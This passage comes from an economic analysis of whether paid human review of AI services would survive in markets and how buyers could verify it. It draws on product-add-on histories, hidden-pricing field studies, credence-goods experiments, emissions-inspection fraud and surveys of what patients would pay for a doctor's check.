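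People in the travel business disagreed about whether such fees are fair. Luciano Armanasco, who runs a tour company, thought charging for a human adviser was reasonable if it was "tied to real value". James Heimers, of the marketing agency Rapp, warned against a fee that works as "a ransom to escape a broken system". Which description fits depends largely on why the customer is calling. Someone who prefers conversation is buying a convenience, but someone whose booking the website cannot handle has no other way to get the basic service. Phone fees are evidence about access to people rather than human review.

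Home alarms are a closer comparison. Many systems send an alert to the owner's phone, and the owner decides what to do. For a monthly fee, staff at a monitoring centre will respond instead and can call the police or fire service. ADT, the largest American alarm company, still had about six million monitoring customers in 2024, so human monitoring can survive as a paid extra alongside cheaper products without it.

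Alarm monitoring probably lasts in part because buyers can easily imagine being asleep or on a plane when the alarm goes off, so they understand what they would be paying for. It probably also helps that one centre can serve a great many homes, since most are quiet most of the time. Monitoring provides escalation rather than human review, so the operator never learns of a burglar the sensors miss.

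### A cockpit warning that most aircraft did not have

Sensors on each side of the Boeing 737 MAX measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing sold a dial showing this angle as an optional extra. An alert that was meant to light up when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds came as standard. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* therefore describes a more complicated failure than the common account, in which Boeing charged extra for a warning that might have prevented two fatal crashes.

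In July 2015, a software supplier's fix for a separate fault made the alert work only on aircraft with the optional dial. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this effect. More than 80% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash lacked the dial, so the standard alert did not work on them.

Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its manuals still described the alert. One employee wrote to a colleague that pilots should know "what they may be missing". By the time Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the problem.

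Nobody can say with confidence that the alert would have prevented either crash. Boeing and the FAA both argued that it was not critical to safety, and Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* states that the company "doesn't put a price on required safety features". But both crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack data, and Boeing told the committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of a failed sensor. The company later stopped charging for the dial. In 2022, Congress required further improvements to the MAX's warning systems, at the manufacturer's expense, under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*.

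This case resembles human review in two ways. Airlines are expert buyers with large engineering departments, yet they could not tell that a safeguard described in their own manuals was missing. Ordinary customers of an AI service would find it much harder to tell that human review was missing. Passengers also had no say in whether an airline bought the dial, just as the tenant in the earlier example had no say in whether the landlord paid for a review of the agreement.

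The software error also shows that a safeguard can depend on an extra that few people buy. An AI company might use its reviewers' corrections to find faults in its system. If few customers paid for review, the company would have fewer corrections, and the unreviewed product could get worse as well.

### Car safety features before and after they became compulsory

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. WardsAuto's *Rollover Ratings Slight ESC* counted 298 models on the market in the technology's early years, when fewer than 10% of American cars had it. It was standard on 74 models, optional on 54 and unavailable on the other 170. Most buyers who went without it therefore hadn't been offered it.

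Government safety ratings did not help much at first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) planned to run its new rollover test without stability control on any model where few buyers chose the option. Ratings for those models would not show what the option could do, so buyers would have less reason to choose it. AI services could face a similar problem if published accuracy figures describe only the version without human review.

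Stability control still spread quickly. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) reports that the share of new vehicles with it rose from 10% in the 2003 model year to 29% in 2006. Manufacturers planned to reach 71% by 2011. NHTSA then required it on all new light vehicles, with full compliance by the 2012 model year for most manufacturers. These shares combine standard and optional equipment, so they do not show how many buyers would have paid for it separately.

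NHTSA expected that raising the share of vehicles with stability control from 71% to 100% would save between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year, at an average cost of $58 per vehicle. Having it on every vehicle rather than none would save between 5,319 and 9,611 lives a year. By these estimates, manufacturers' own plans would have delivered about 70% of the benefit without a rule. This is good but not conclusive evidence that a safety feature doesn't always need a mandate. Manufacturers submitted those plans in the summer of 2006, after Congress had ordered NHTSA to propose a rule on rollovers by that October, so some may have been preparing for the rule.

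General Motors offered air bags as an option in the mid-1970s and expected to sell 100,000 cars with them. It sold about 10,000 and dropped the option in 1976, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, a later study for NHTSA that drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, found that a seller first had to calm buyers' fears and doubts about the product. Federal law eventually required air bags in new cars.

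Buyers who turned down early air bags may have had good reason to hesitate. Air bags killed some passengers who had been thrown forward before the bag opened, and regulators approved less powerful ones in 1997. Human reviewers miss errors too, so low sales of human review could mean that customers reasonably doubt it works, not that they are ignoring a good product.

### Why some extras lasted

Cost explains much of the difference between stability control and the petrol attendant. Once a car had anti-lock brakes, adding stability control cost only about $111. A manufacturer could design it once and install it in millions of vehicles, so it became practical to include it in the price of every car. An attendant's time costs about as much for the millionth customer as for the first.

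Buyers' ability to judge an extra also affected whether it survived, but did not always help it. Drivers knew exactly what an attendant did and most chose to do it themselves, while many home alarm owners, who also understand what a monitoring centre does, pay for the service. To judge air bags and stability control, buyers had to imagine a crash that would probably never happen. Human review has costs like an attendant's, and its benefits are rare and hard to see, like a safety feature's. The combination makes it less likely to survive than either trait alone would suggest.

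The closest AI equivalent of stability control may be a second AI model that checks the first one's work. It could be cheap enough to include in every sale, as stability control eventually was, and it might catch many of the same errors as a human reviewer. But customers would still have lost the human, and the second model could share some of the first one's weaknesses.

Regulators required air bags and stability control in every new car, but they had crash data of a kind that is harder to collect for many AI services. Police file reports on crashes, so NHTSA could compare the records of cars with and without the technology. To make a similar case for human review, a regulator would need to know how many errors reviewers catch and how much harm those errors would have caused, but someone whose AI-drafted contract contains a bad clause has no obvious place to report it.

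### Do companies gain by showing a price late?

The cases so far concern whether people buy an extra, while field studies of online sales and airlines examine more closely how companies price one. Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts that companies can profit from a charge that some customers overlook, and three studies test parts of the model.

Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, sold iPods through online auctions in Taiwan and Ireland, varying the shipping charge and whether the listing's title disclosed it. They also studied a change to eBay's American site that let buyers see shipping costs in search results. When the charge was hard to see, raising it increased the seller's total revenue, because bidders did not lower their bids by the full amount of the increase. When the charge was low, sellers earned more by disclosing it. By that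 reasoning, an AI service that charges little for human review would benefit from advertising the price.

The ticket resale site StubHub ran a much larger experiment in 2015, which Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and Tadelis (2021) describe in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. StubHub showed some users the full price from the start and showed others its fees only at checkout. Users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more, were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase, and chose better seats. The timing of the fees affected even experienced users.

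Buyers from these sellers had to pay the shipping charge or the ticket fee, but customers can decline a human review, so the results do not show how many people would buy one. They do suggest that a company would sell more reviews, or charge more for them, if it offered the review after customers had entered their details and were close to finishing. Showing the price that late would be unfair to some customers, but it could help keep paid review available.

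Airline bag fees are a better match, because passengers can avoid them by travelling light. Most large American airlines included a checked bag in the fare until around 2008, when they began charging for it separately. *Product Unbundling in the Travel Industry* (2015), by Brueckner and co-authors, found that average fares fell when an airline introduced a bag fee, but by less than the fee, so passengers who checked a bag paid more in total and those who didn't paid less.

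If an airline introduces a bag fee and its fares fall by less than the fee, that alone does not show that it is exploiting passengers. If half of passengers pay a $25 bag fee, the airline collects an average of $12.50 per passenger, so returning all of that money through lower fares would reduce them by only $12.50. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI service that took human review out of its base price and sold it separately. The base price would fall, customers who declined the review would save money, and those who still wanted it would probably pay more than before.

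The comparison fails in one respect, because a passenger knows whether they have a suitcase, but a customer may not know that their tax return is unusual enough to need a review.

### Can AI shopping assistants undo hidden pricing?

An AI assistant that reads the small print and acts for its user might make hidden charges much less profitable. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in a real marketplace, where a small tool that displayed the full price removed most of the overcharge from late fees for its users. Huang and Xiao study what happens once sellers respond, and whether people without an assistant end up paying more.

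In a simulated car rental market, language models played the customers, the assistants and six competing sellers. Sellers charged about $70 a day, less than the $80 it cost them to supply the car, and made up the difference through two charges in a twenty-clause contract. One was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which the customer could cancel online before a deadline. The other was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which the customer could avoid only by filling the tank in person.

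Half of the customers then received an assistant. Huang and Xiao ran each market with and without the assistants, and with sellers who either could or could not change their prices. Across 30 markets, assistants that could act for their users saved them $13.70 per rental day when sellers' prices were fixed and $8.70 when sellers could change them. About $5 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The rest came from avoiding taxi fares, since customers without an assistant sometimes failed to finish a booking and had to spend $120 on taxis.

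Customers in the simulation mostly knew about the charges. They opened the terms on 83% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised timely cancellations to 97%, and one that only gave advice raised them to 93%. In these markets, at least, the assistants helped mainly by getting customers to act.

Sellers responded by raising the daily rate by an average of $4.40 and lowering their fees. This is close to what critics of hidden pricing want, with more of the cost in the advertised price and less in the small print. In theory, customers without assistants would lose out, since they would pay the higher rate and might still pay the fees. A forecast from a simpler version of the market put their loss at $3.60 a day, but in the full simulation it averaged 38 cents, too small to distinguish from zero.

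That result may be too optimistic about real markets, because the simulated customers read the terms far more often than people do. Huang and Xiao compare their 83% with field research in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. When they replaced the customers with simple programs that did not read the terms, people without assistants lost an average of $5.60 a day, although that estimate was very uncertain. The sellers' behaviour also depended heavily on which language model played them. With a different model, 87% of sellers' offers carried no fees.

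Companies can also keep assistants out simply by accepting cancellations only by phone. When sellers did this, customers with assistants cancelled in time on just 13% of rentals. A human on the phone can therefore help a company keep collecting a hidden charge as well as help a customer, especially if the company makes that person hard to reach.

Assistants like these could probably make the price of human review harder to hide. An assistant comparing AI tax services could find the price of a review within seconds, include it in the total and cancel the review if the user did not want it. Finding out what the review consisted of would be much harder, because the price list would look the same whether the reviewer spent nine minutes or thirty seconds on each return.

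## Can buyers tell whether a human really checked?

Buyers usually can't tell. A finished tax return looks the same whether a reviewer spent ten minutes on it or two seconds. A customer who pays for human review therefore depends on the company's honesty, unless something else gives the company a reason to do the work.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. Some use it for products whose results customers can see without knowing whether they needed everything the seller supplied. For example, a car owner can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed all the new parts. Others use it for products with a property that customers want but can't observe even after buying, such as electricity from a low-emissions source. Human review has both problems. Customers don't know whether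 their tax return contains an error that a reviewer would catch, and they can't see whether anyone checked.

Experience does not help buyers much. In the earlier example, the AI made a serious error in 4% of cases and reviewers caught 60% of those errors, leaving serious errors in 1.6% of cases. Someone who filed forty annual returns with the unreviewed service would have about a one-in-five chance of never having a serious error. A consumer magazine comparing the reviewed and unreviewed services would need about 740 finished returns from each, with every error identified, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

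### Three ways a paid check can fail

Sometimes nobody does the check at all. In vehicle emissions testing, for example, a garage can pass a dirty car by testing a clean one in its place. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an undercover audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 that caught nearly 10% of garages doing this. In Atlanta, inspectors used a similar trick to pass 1,400 faulty vehicles in five months.

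A person may also do the check too quickly for it to matter. In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to flag claims for tests or treatments that were not on its list for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors signed off the denials in batches. According to company records, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures that patients had already received. A simple mismatch may well need little medical judgement, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have considered whether the patient was an exception.

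Finally, the company may have nobody qualified to do the check. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2024 that the company had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to assess its quality. An order finalized in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming, without evidence, that it performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay had promised work as good as a lawyer's, not that a lawyer would read each document. A company that advertises "expert review" but has an expert glance at each document for two seconds would be harder to catch, because its claim is literally true.

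### What made sellers honest in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade in a simulated credence-goods market, in groups of four customers and four sellers, for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer had a 50% chance of needing the better of two services. The basic service cost the seller 2 points to supply and the better one 6. Customers gained 10 points, minus the price, if the service was good enough for their problem. If it wasn't, they gained nothing and still paid the price.

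The seller posted a price for each service, and the customer decided whether to buy without knowing which one they needed. The seller then learned what the customer needed, chose which service to supply and, in some versions, could charge the price of the other. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. For an AI tax company, the basic service would be a return prepared by the AI alone, and the better one would add a proper review.

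The experiment had 16 versions, which combined four conditions:

- Liability: sellers had to supply a service good enough for the customer's problem.
- Verifiability: sellers could charge only for the service they had actually supplied.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not learn how those sellers had treated others.
- Competition: customers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them.

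Without any of these conditions, standard theory predicts no trade. A selfish seller always supplies the basic service and charges for the better one. The basic service solves the customer's problem half the time, which is worth an average of 5 points, so the customer should pay no more than 3. At that price the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 it would get by not trading. Theory also predicts that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market work perfectly.

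Liability worked nearly that well, but verifiability alone made almost no difference. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that customers and sellers achieved together.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice of seller, sellers anonymous | 18% | 16% | 84% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% |
| Competition and reputation | 14% | 46% | 96% |

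In the simplest version, which had neither rule, customers who needed the better service got the basic one 53% of the time. With verifiability it was 60%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Customers in both versions earned about 1 point a round, less than if they had never bought. But 27% of sellers in the version with neither rule supplied the right service in every round, even though they would have earned more by cheating.

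Verifiability failed largely because of how sellers set their prices. The most common prices under verifiability were 6 points for the basic service and 8 for the better one, which left a profit of 4 on the basic service and only 2 on the better one. A seller who had to bill honestly could therefore still earn more by giving everyone the basic service. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that requiring mechanics to put the replaced parts in the customer's boot as proof of their work would not solve the problem.

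The same problem arises when an AI company decides which cases to send to a reviewer. If it earns more on the cases it doesn't send, an accurate record of its reviews gives it no reason to send more. Proof should help more when the customer has bought a review as an add-on, because the company then only has to show that it did the work. When customers couldn't verify which service they had received, sellers in the simplest version overcharged 88% of the time when a customer needed and received only the basic service.

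With neither rule in force, competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 points to 5.35, and the share of customers who bought rose from 45% to 73%. The service did not improve. Customers who needed the better service did not get it 73% of the time, compared with 53% without competition, though this increase was not statistically significant.

When liability and competition applied together, customers did very well, but sellers averaged only 1.23 points a round, less than they would have received for staying out of the market. Students in a 16-round game may accept that, but a real company that loses money on honest reviews would probably stop offering them.

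Some features of the experiment make human review look more reliable than it would be in a real market. Customers learned at the end of each round whether the service had solved their problem, while a taxpayer may not hear about an error for years. The liability rule also made it impossible for sellers to supply too little, whereas a real seller who is liable usually pays afterwards, if the customer can prove the fault. On the other hand, many real reviewers may stay honest to protect a professional licence or a career, and the students in the experiment had neither at stake.

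### Hospitals under two pricing systems

English hospitals provide evidence from outside the laboratory. From 1991, the National Health Service made them compete for contracts at negotiable prices. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) measured hospital quality in this period by deaths after heart attacks, which buyers at the time could not easily observe. Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates but shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues conclude that these hospitals let unobserved quality fall to improve waiting times, which buyers could observe.

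The timing supports that explanation. In an earlier version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most strongly. The government later played competition down and, after 1997, discouraged it. But heart attacks are emergencies, so patients rarely shop around. Hospitals might have improved the services that patients could choose, and overall quality could then have risen.

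In 2006, the NHS brought back competition, but hospitals now received a fixed payment based on the patient's diagnosis, so they couldn't win patients by charging less. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and a website showed waiting times and distances. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) summarises a study of these reforms by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, who had also worked on the earlier research. This time, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and spending did not rise detectably.

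A fixed price can reverse the effect of competition because it changes what a company gains by cutting quality. Suppose a tax service spends $1 per return on AI and could spend another $9 on a proper review. If it sets its own price, it can skip the review and charge up to $9 less. Every customer sees the lower price, but few notice that the review is missing. If a regulator fixes the price at $30, the company can't attract customers by passing on the saving. It earns $29 on an unreviewed return and $20 on a reviewed one, so reviewing pays if it brings in more than 45% more customers. That is easier when the company has many rivals, because it has more customers to win from them.

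The fixed price also has to be high enough. At $9, the company would lose $1 on every reviewed return and would have no reason to attract more customers by reviewing well. Something like this may have happened with hip and knee replacements after the 2006 reforms. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that public hospitals with more rivals reduced quality for these operations and made patients wait longer. The researchers think this was probably because hospitals lost more money on these operations at the regulated price.

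Some buyers must also be able to recognise quality, or a company with a fixed price will keep the $9. After the 2006 reforms, patients moved towards hospitals with better heart-attack survival and fewer infections. Because the reforms changed prices, choice and information at about the same time, the comparison with the 1990s can't show how much of the improvement came from fixed prices alone.

Consumer AI services set their own prices, and their customers can see price and speed far more easily than the quality of a review. The hospital market of the 1990s is therefore the closer comparison. It suggests that companies under pressure would cut the time reviewers spend before cutting anything customers notice.

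### When customers prefer a lenient check

Fixed prices did not keep emissions inspectors honest in New York State. Private garages tested cars for a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers had little reason to object, because they wanted to pass and other people breathed most of the pollution.

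Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. On average, 7% of cars failed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what else the analysis took into account. Even at the lowest estimate, one more competitor led garages to pass about one in every hundred cars that they would otherwise have failed. The effect continued up to about the sixth competitor.

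The details make an innocent explanation unlikely. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages trying to win customers responded to nearby competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat, and almost disappeared in newer ones.

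Some AI customers are in the same position as these drivers. A patient who wants a prescription renewed may prefer a reviewer who rarely refuses, and a taxpayer may prefer one who doesn't question a doubtful deduction. These customers might notice that a company's review is lax and choose it for that reason. Competition would then weaken the review even if customers could judge its quality perfectly, and a minimum price would not help. The problem is smaller for a customer who wants a contract free of mistakes, because that customer benefits from a careful reviewer.

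### Ways of proving that a review happened

Customers can use a reviewer's name and licence number to confirm that the reviewer is qualified, and the number of documents the reviewer signs can show whether the checks were rushed. An accountant who signs 2,000 returns in an eight-hour day spends at most about 14 seconds on each, on average. A company that wanted customers to trust its reviews could publish how many each reviewer completes in a day.

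The 1.2-second average came from Cigna's own records, so an outsider who sees a company's logs can spot rushed reviews. But a company that keeps its own log can shape what it records, and a reviewer can leave a document open while doing something else. Review time is also a rough measure, since a specialist may need only a minute for a simple return.

An outside auditor could learn more by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. With 100 planted errors, reviewers who catch 60% of errors on average would usually score between 50% and 70%, while people who barely look would score far lower. This test takes much less work than comparing 740 finished returns from each service, and nobody has to wait for a customer to suffer a loss. The auditor should choose the errors, because a company could warn its reviewers about errors it had chosen itself. The planted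 errors would also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers might learn to spot only the planted ones.

In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, revoked 66 garages' inspection licences and suspended 109. That was about one audit for every thousand tests in Bennett and colleagues' data, in which garages with more competitors still passed more cars. Fraud might have been much worse without the audits. The difference between older and newer cars suggests that making a check harder to fake can work better than trying to catch people who faked it.

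With certification, buyers have to trust the certifier instead. If AI companies choose and pay who certifies their reviews, they can look for a lenient certifier, much as drivers look for a garage that will pass their cars. Bond issuers pay for their own ratings, and research by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that these ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. A certifier that companies can't choose, or one that customers pay, would have less reason to be lenient.

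Repeat business is a weak safeguard when customers rarely discover bad work. In the laboratory, reputation alone did not significantly reduce how often customers who needed the better service failed to get it. Reputation helped more when combined with verifiability and competition, where the rate was 36%, compared with 60% under verifiability alone. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which customers always found out when a seller had cheated them and reputation had a much larger effect. A business that orders translations every week and hears complaints about them could probably learn which service reviews properly, but someone who buys a will once could not. With emissions tests, repeat business made things worse, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

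A company that guarantees its work doesn't need to prove that anyone checked it. Suppose a tax service promises to cover losses from its errors, and a serious error costs the customer $500. At the 4% error rate without review, the company pays out an average of $20 per return, compared with $8 after review. The $9 review therefore saves $12 in payouts, which gives the company a reason to review properly even if nobody is watching. Including $1 for the AI, a guaranteed return costs $18 to supply with a reviewer and $21 without one, so price competition would favour keeping the reviewer.

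The guarantee works this way only if customers find the errors and claim for them. If customers claim for a quarter of the errors, a guaranteed return costs $12 to supply with a reviewer and $6 without one, so the company that dropped its reviewer can offer the same guarantee at half the price.

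## How much will people pay for safety and for a human check?

Even when customers can trust that a human check is real, they will buy it only if it seems worth the price. There is little direct evidence on what people will pay for human review of consumer AI, so this section starts with what they pay for other protection, such as smoke alarms, safer food and mosquito nets. Since 2025, researchers have also estimated what a doctor's involvement in medical AI is worth to patients, mostly through surveys.

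### How researchers measure willingness to pay

Purchases are the most direct evidence of what people will pay. If 30% of customers buy a $9 human review, it is worth at least $9 to them. But the sales don't show whether those customers would have paid $20, or whether the other 70% would have paid $5 or missed the offer. Researchers can learn more by offering the same product to different people at randomly chosen prices.

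Researchers can also ask people to bid, under rules that make it best to bid honestly. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this for subscriptions to AI assistants. Participants named the most they would pay for a week's access, and could buy it at what it cost the researchers to provide, but only if their bid was at least that high. The bid therefore decides whether someone buys, but not what they pay. Suppose a review is worth $6 to someone. If they bid $4 and the price turns out to be $5, they miss a purchase that would have left them $1 better off. If they bid $8 and the price is $7, they pay $1 more than the review is worth to them.

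Most studies of AI instead use choice surveys, in which people pick between imaginary services that differ in price and other features. The researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a service's appeal and how much each unit of cost takes away, then divide the first number by the second to estimate what people would pay for the feature. For example, Xu, Fu and Wang (2025), in *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, found that having a physician confirm the AI's work added 0.7248 to a service's score, while each yuan of monthly cost took away 0.0315. The physician's confirmation was therefore worth 0.7248 ÷ 0.0315, or about 23 yuan a month.

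In surveys, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. They don't have to pay the imaginary charge, and agreeing to it can feel responsible when the question is about health. A survey also draws attention to a feature that a busy customer might never notice. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and in some studies the gap was far larger. At the median ratio, someone who says they would pay $12 would actually pay about $9.

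People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey of about 220 patients, 36% agreed they would pay an additional fee for AI to look for diseases that a doctor might miss. But when asked how much they would pay if insurance did not cover it, 57% said between $20 and $100.

### What people pay for ordinary safety

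Economists can use a purchase to estimate what someone will pay to reduce a risk. If a smoke alarm costs $10 a year and lowers the risk of a death in the household by 1 in 100,000, a household that buys one is paying at a rate of $1 million per death avoided. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) collected such estimates in *The Value of a Statistical Life*. Two studies of smoke detectors in American homes gave about $0.8 million and $2.6 million. The typical estimate from the extra pay American workers receive for dangerous jobs was about $7 million. The smoke-detector figures may be too low, because a household that bought a cheap alarm might have been willing to pay much more.

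Food-safety auctions avoid that problem because participants bid real money. In *Valuing Food Safety in Experimental Auction Markets* (Hayes, Shogren and colleagues, 1995), participants received an ordinary sandwich and could bid to swap it for one with a much lower risk of food poisoning. They had to eat the sandwich they ended up with. On average, they paid about 70 cents a meal for the safer food, but their bids for protection from a particular germ seemed to reflect a general wish for safe food more than how large the risk from that germ was.

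If customers value human review in the same way, they might pay several dollars for the words "checked by a human" but not much more for a check that catches twice as many errors. A company could then sell reviews at a good price but have little reason to make them thorough.

### When a small charge makes most people go without

Field experiments in poor countries have found that even small charges can greatly reduce the number of people who get protection. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, varied the price of insecticide-treated mosquito nets for pregnant women at Kenyan clinics. Raising the price from zero to 60 cents, about a tenth of the net's cost, cut the share of women who took one by 60 percentage points. Kremer and Miguel (2007), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, found that a small fee for deworming drugs in Kenyan schools reduced treatment by 80%.

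Cohen and Dupas found no sign that charging for nets directed them to the women who needed them most and would use them, though this is a common argument for charging. Women who paid for a net were no more likely to use it than women who received one free, and they were no sicker than the clinics' other patients.

Most American workers earn $9 in well under an hour, so few would skip a human review of an AI answer because they lacked the cash that day. Adding the review may take a single click if the service already has their card details. These differences should make demand drop less than it did among the Kenyan women. But those women were buying protection from a familiar disease, while an AI customer would be paying to avoid an error they may never have heard of, in an answer that already looks finished.

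Starting to charge for something that was free may still matter in a rich country, because people must then decide whether to buy what they used to receive automatically. If a tax service that has always included review begins to charge even $1 for it, some customers will probably drop it without considering its value.

Free trials might make customers more willing to pay for human review. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) found that Kenyan households given a free or heavily subsidised bed net were more willing to pay for another a year later. Those households had learned what a net was like by sleeping under it, but a customer whose free review finds no mistakes learns much less, and may even conclude that the AI didn't need checking.

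### What patients would pay for a doctor's check

The earlier evidence on AI was discouraging. *Consumers are willing to pay a price* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary personal AI assistants. Respondents valued assistants that could explain their decisions, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel out that value. In a 2021 working paper on the same survey, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly produce such AI and that regulation was needed. The survey came before ChatGPT, and a mistake by a personal assistant usually does little harm. An explanation also differs from a human check because the customer still has to do the checking.

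Patients put a higher value on a doctor. Xu and colleagues asked 203 people in China's Hubei province who had tuberculosis or had recovered from it to choose between remote-care services costing 0, 25 or 50 yuan a month. The most automated version used escalation, meaning health workers stepped in only when necessary or for key decisions. Patients would pay 23 yuan a month more (about $6 after adjusting for Chinese prices) for human review, in which health workers confirmed the AI's results.

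Patients would pay 26 yuan more than for the most automated version if a physician ran the service and used AI only to analyse data. They would pay nearly as much, 23 yuan more, for a version in which a doctor checked the AI, but that version also promised guidance and support, which may account for some of the difference. Each question offered two services and respondents could not turn both down, which may make the paid versions look more popular than they would be.

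*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this type. The largest amount that members of the public would pay for human involvement came from an Australian survey about radiation therapy, in which 533 people would pay US$79 more for AI that assisted clinicians than for AI that acted alone. Dividing by 1.35 to allow for exaggeration leaves about $59, enough for six $9 reviews. The same adjustment reduces the tuberculosis patients' $6 a month to less than $5, which would not pay for one review. All 27 studies used hypothetical choices, and none tested whether people later behaved as they said they would.

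### When the money was real

In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) sold help from either an AI or a human for real money. Their 158 students in Japan read 22 news articles and estimated what percentage of each AI had written, earning more for accurate answers. Before each half of the experiment, they bid between 0 and 500 yen for help. Some bid for a detector based on ChatGPT and others for a two-minute chat with a fellow student. The AI-written text came from either GPT-2, an old and weak model, or the much better GPT-4o. The table gives average bids in yen and how much less students earned with help than alone, counting each student's own bid as the price of the help.

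| Help offered | AI text written by | First bid | Second bid | Loss with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | GPT-2 | 202 | 213 | 278 |
| Fellow student | GPT-2 | 87 | 76 | 225 |
| AI detector | GPT-4o | 207 | 244 | 310 |
| Fellow student | GPT-4o | 110 | 92 | 156 |

Students bid about twice as much for the AI detector as for chats with a person, although the detector did not improve their accuracy any more than the chats did. They bid twice, and between bids they saw how well they had done with and without help. Even so, students offered the detector were more likely than the others to raise their second bid.

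The human they could pay for was another student with no special skill, and people may expect a machine to be good at recognising machine-written text, so this result does not show that people would pay more for AI than for a tax accountant. The losses are more relevant to human review, because they show that people can pay too much for help even after seeing their own results. A customer who buys a contract review usually gets no such feedback, so a high price for reviews would be weak evidence that they work.

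### Accuracy, or the human?

People may pay for a human because they want a more accurate result, someone to hold responsible if the result is wrong, or company, or because they prefer things made by people. Only the first two reasons create demand for oversight, since the other two don't require anyone to check the AI.

Several studies try to separate how much people value accuracy from how much they value human involvement. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences in waiting time instead of money, because breast screening is free in Australia. Two radiologists currently read each mammogram, and results take about 14 days. The 802 respondents, all eligible for screening, would accept AI in place of one radiologist if results came 10 days sooner. To accept AI alone, they would need results 39 days sooner,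 which is impossible because it exceeds the current wait.

In the study's main model, raising the AI's accuracy from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them offset only about half of the objection to AI working alone. Respondents may have doubted the accuracy figures, or wanted someone to answer for the result.

But these averages combine three groups with very different preferences. About 40% of respondents cared most about accuracy and had no significant objection to AI reading the scans alone. Another 42% strongly objected to that, and the remaining 18% objected to every use of AI, especially by foreign, profit-making owners. If AI becomes more accurate than radiologists, the first group may see no reason to pay for a radiologist, but many of the others would still want one.

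Only 21% of respondents had known that two radiologists read every scan, so most were defending a check they hadn't realised they were getting. If a screening service had dropped one of the radiologists without telling patients, few would have known to object.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. All the visits cost the same, so the choices show what people preferred but not how much they would pay for it.

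| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Clinician present | 18 percentage points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 25 |
| AI better than a specialist | 33 |
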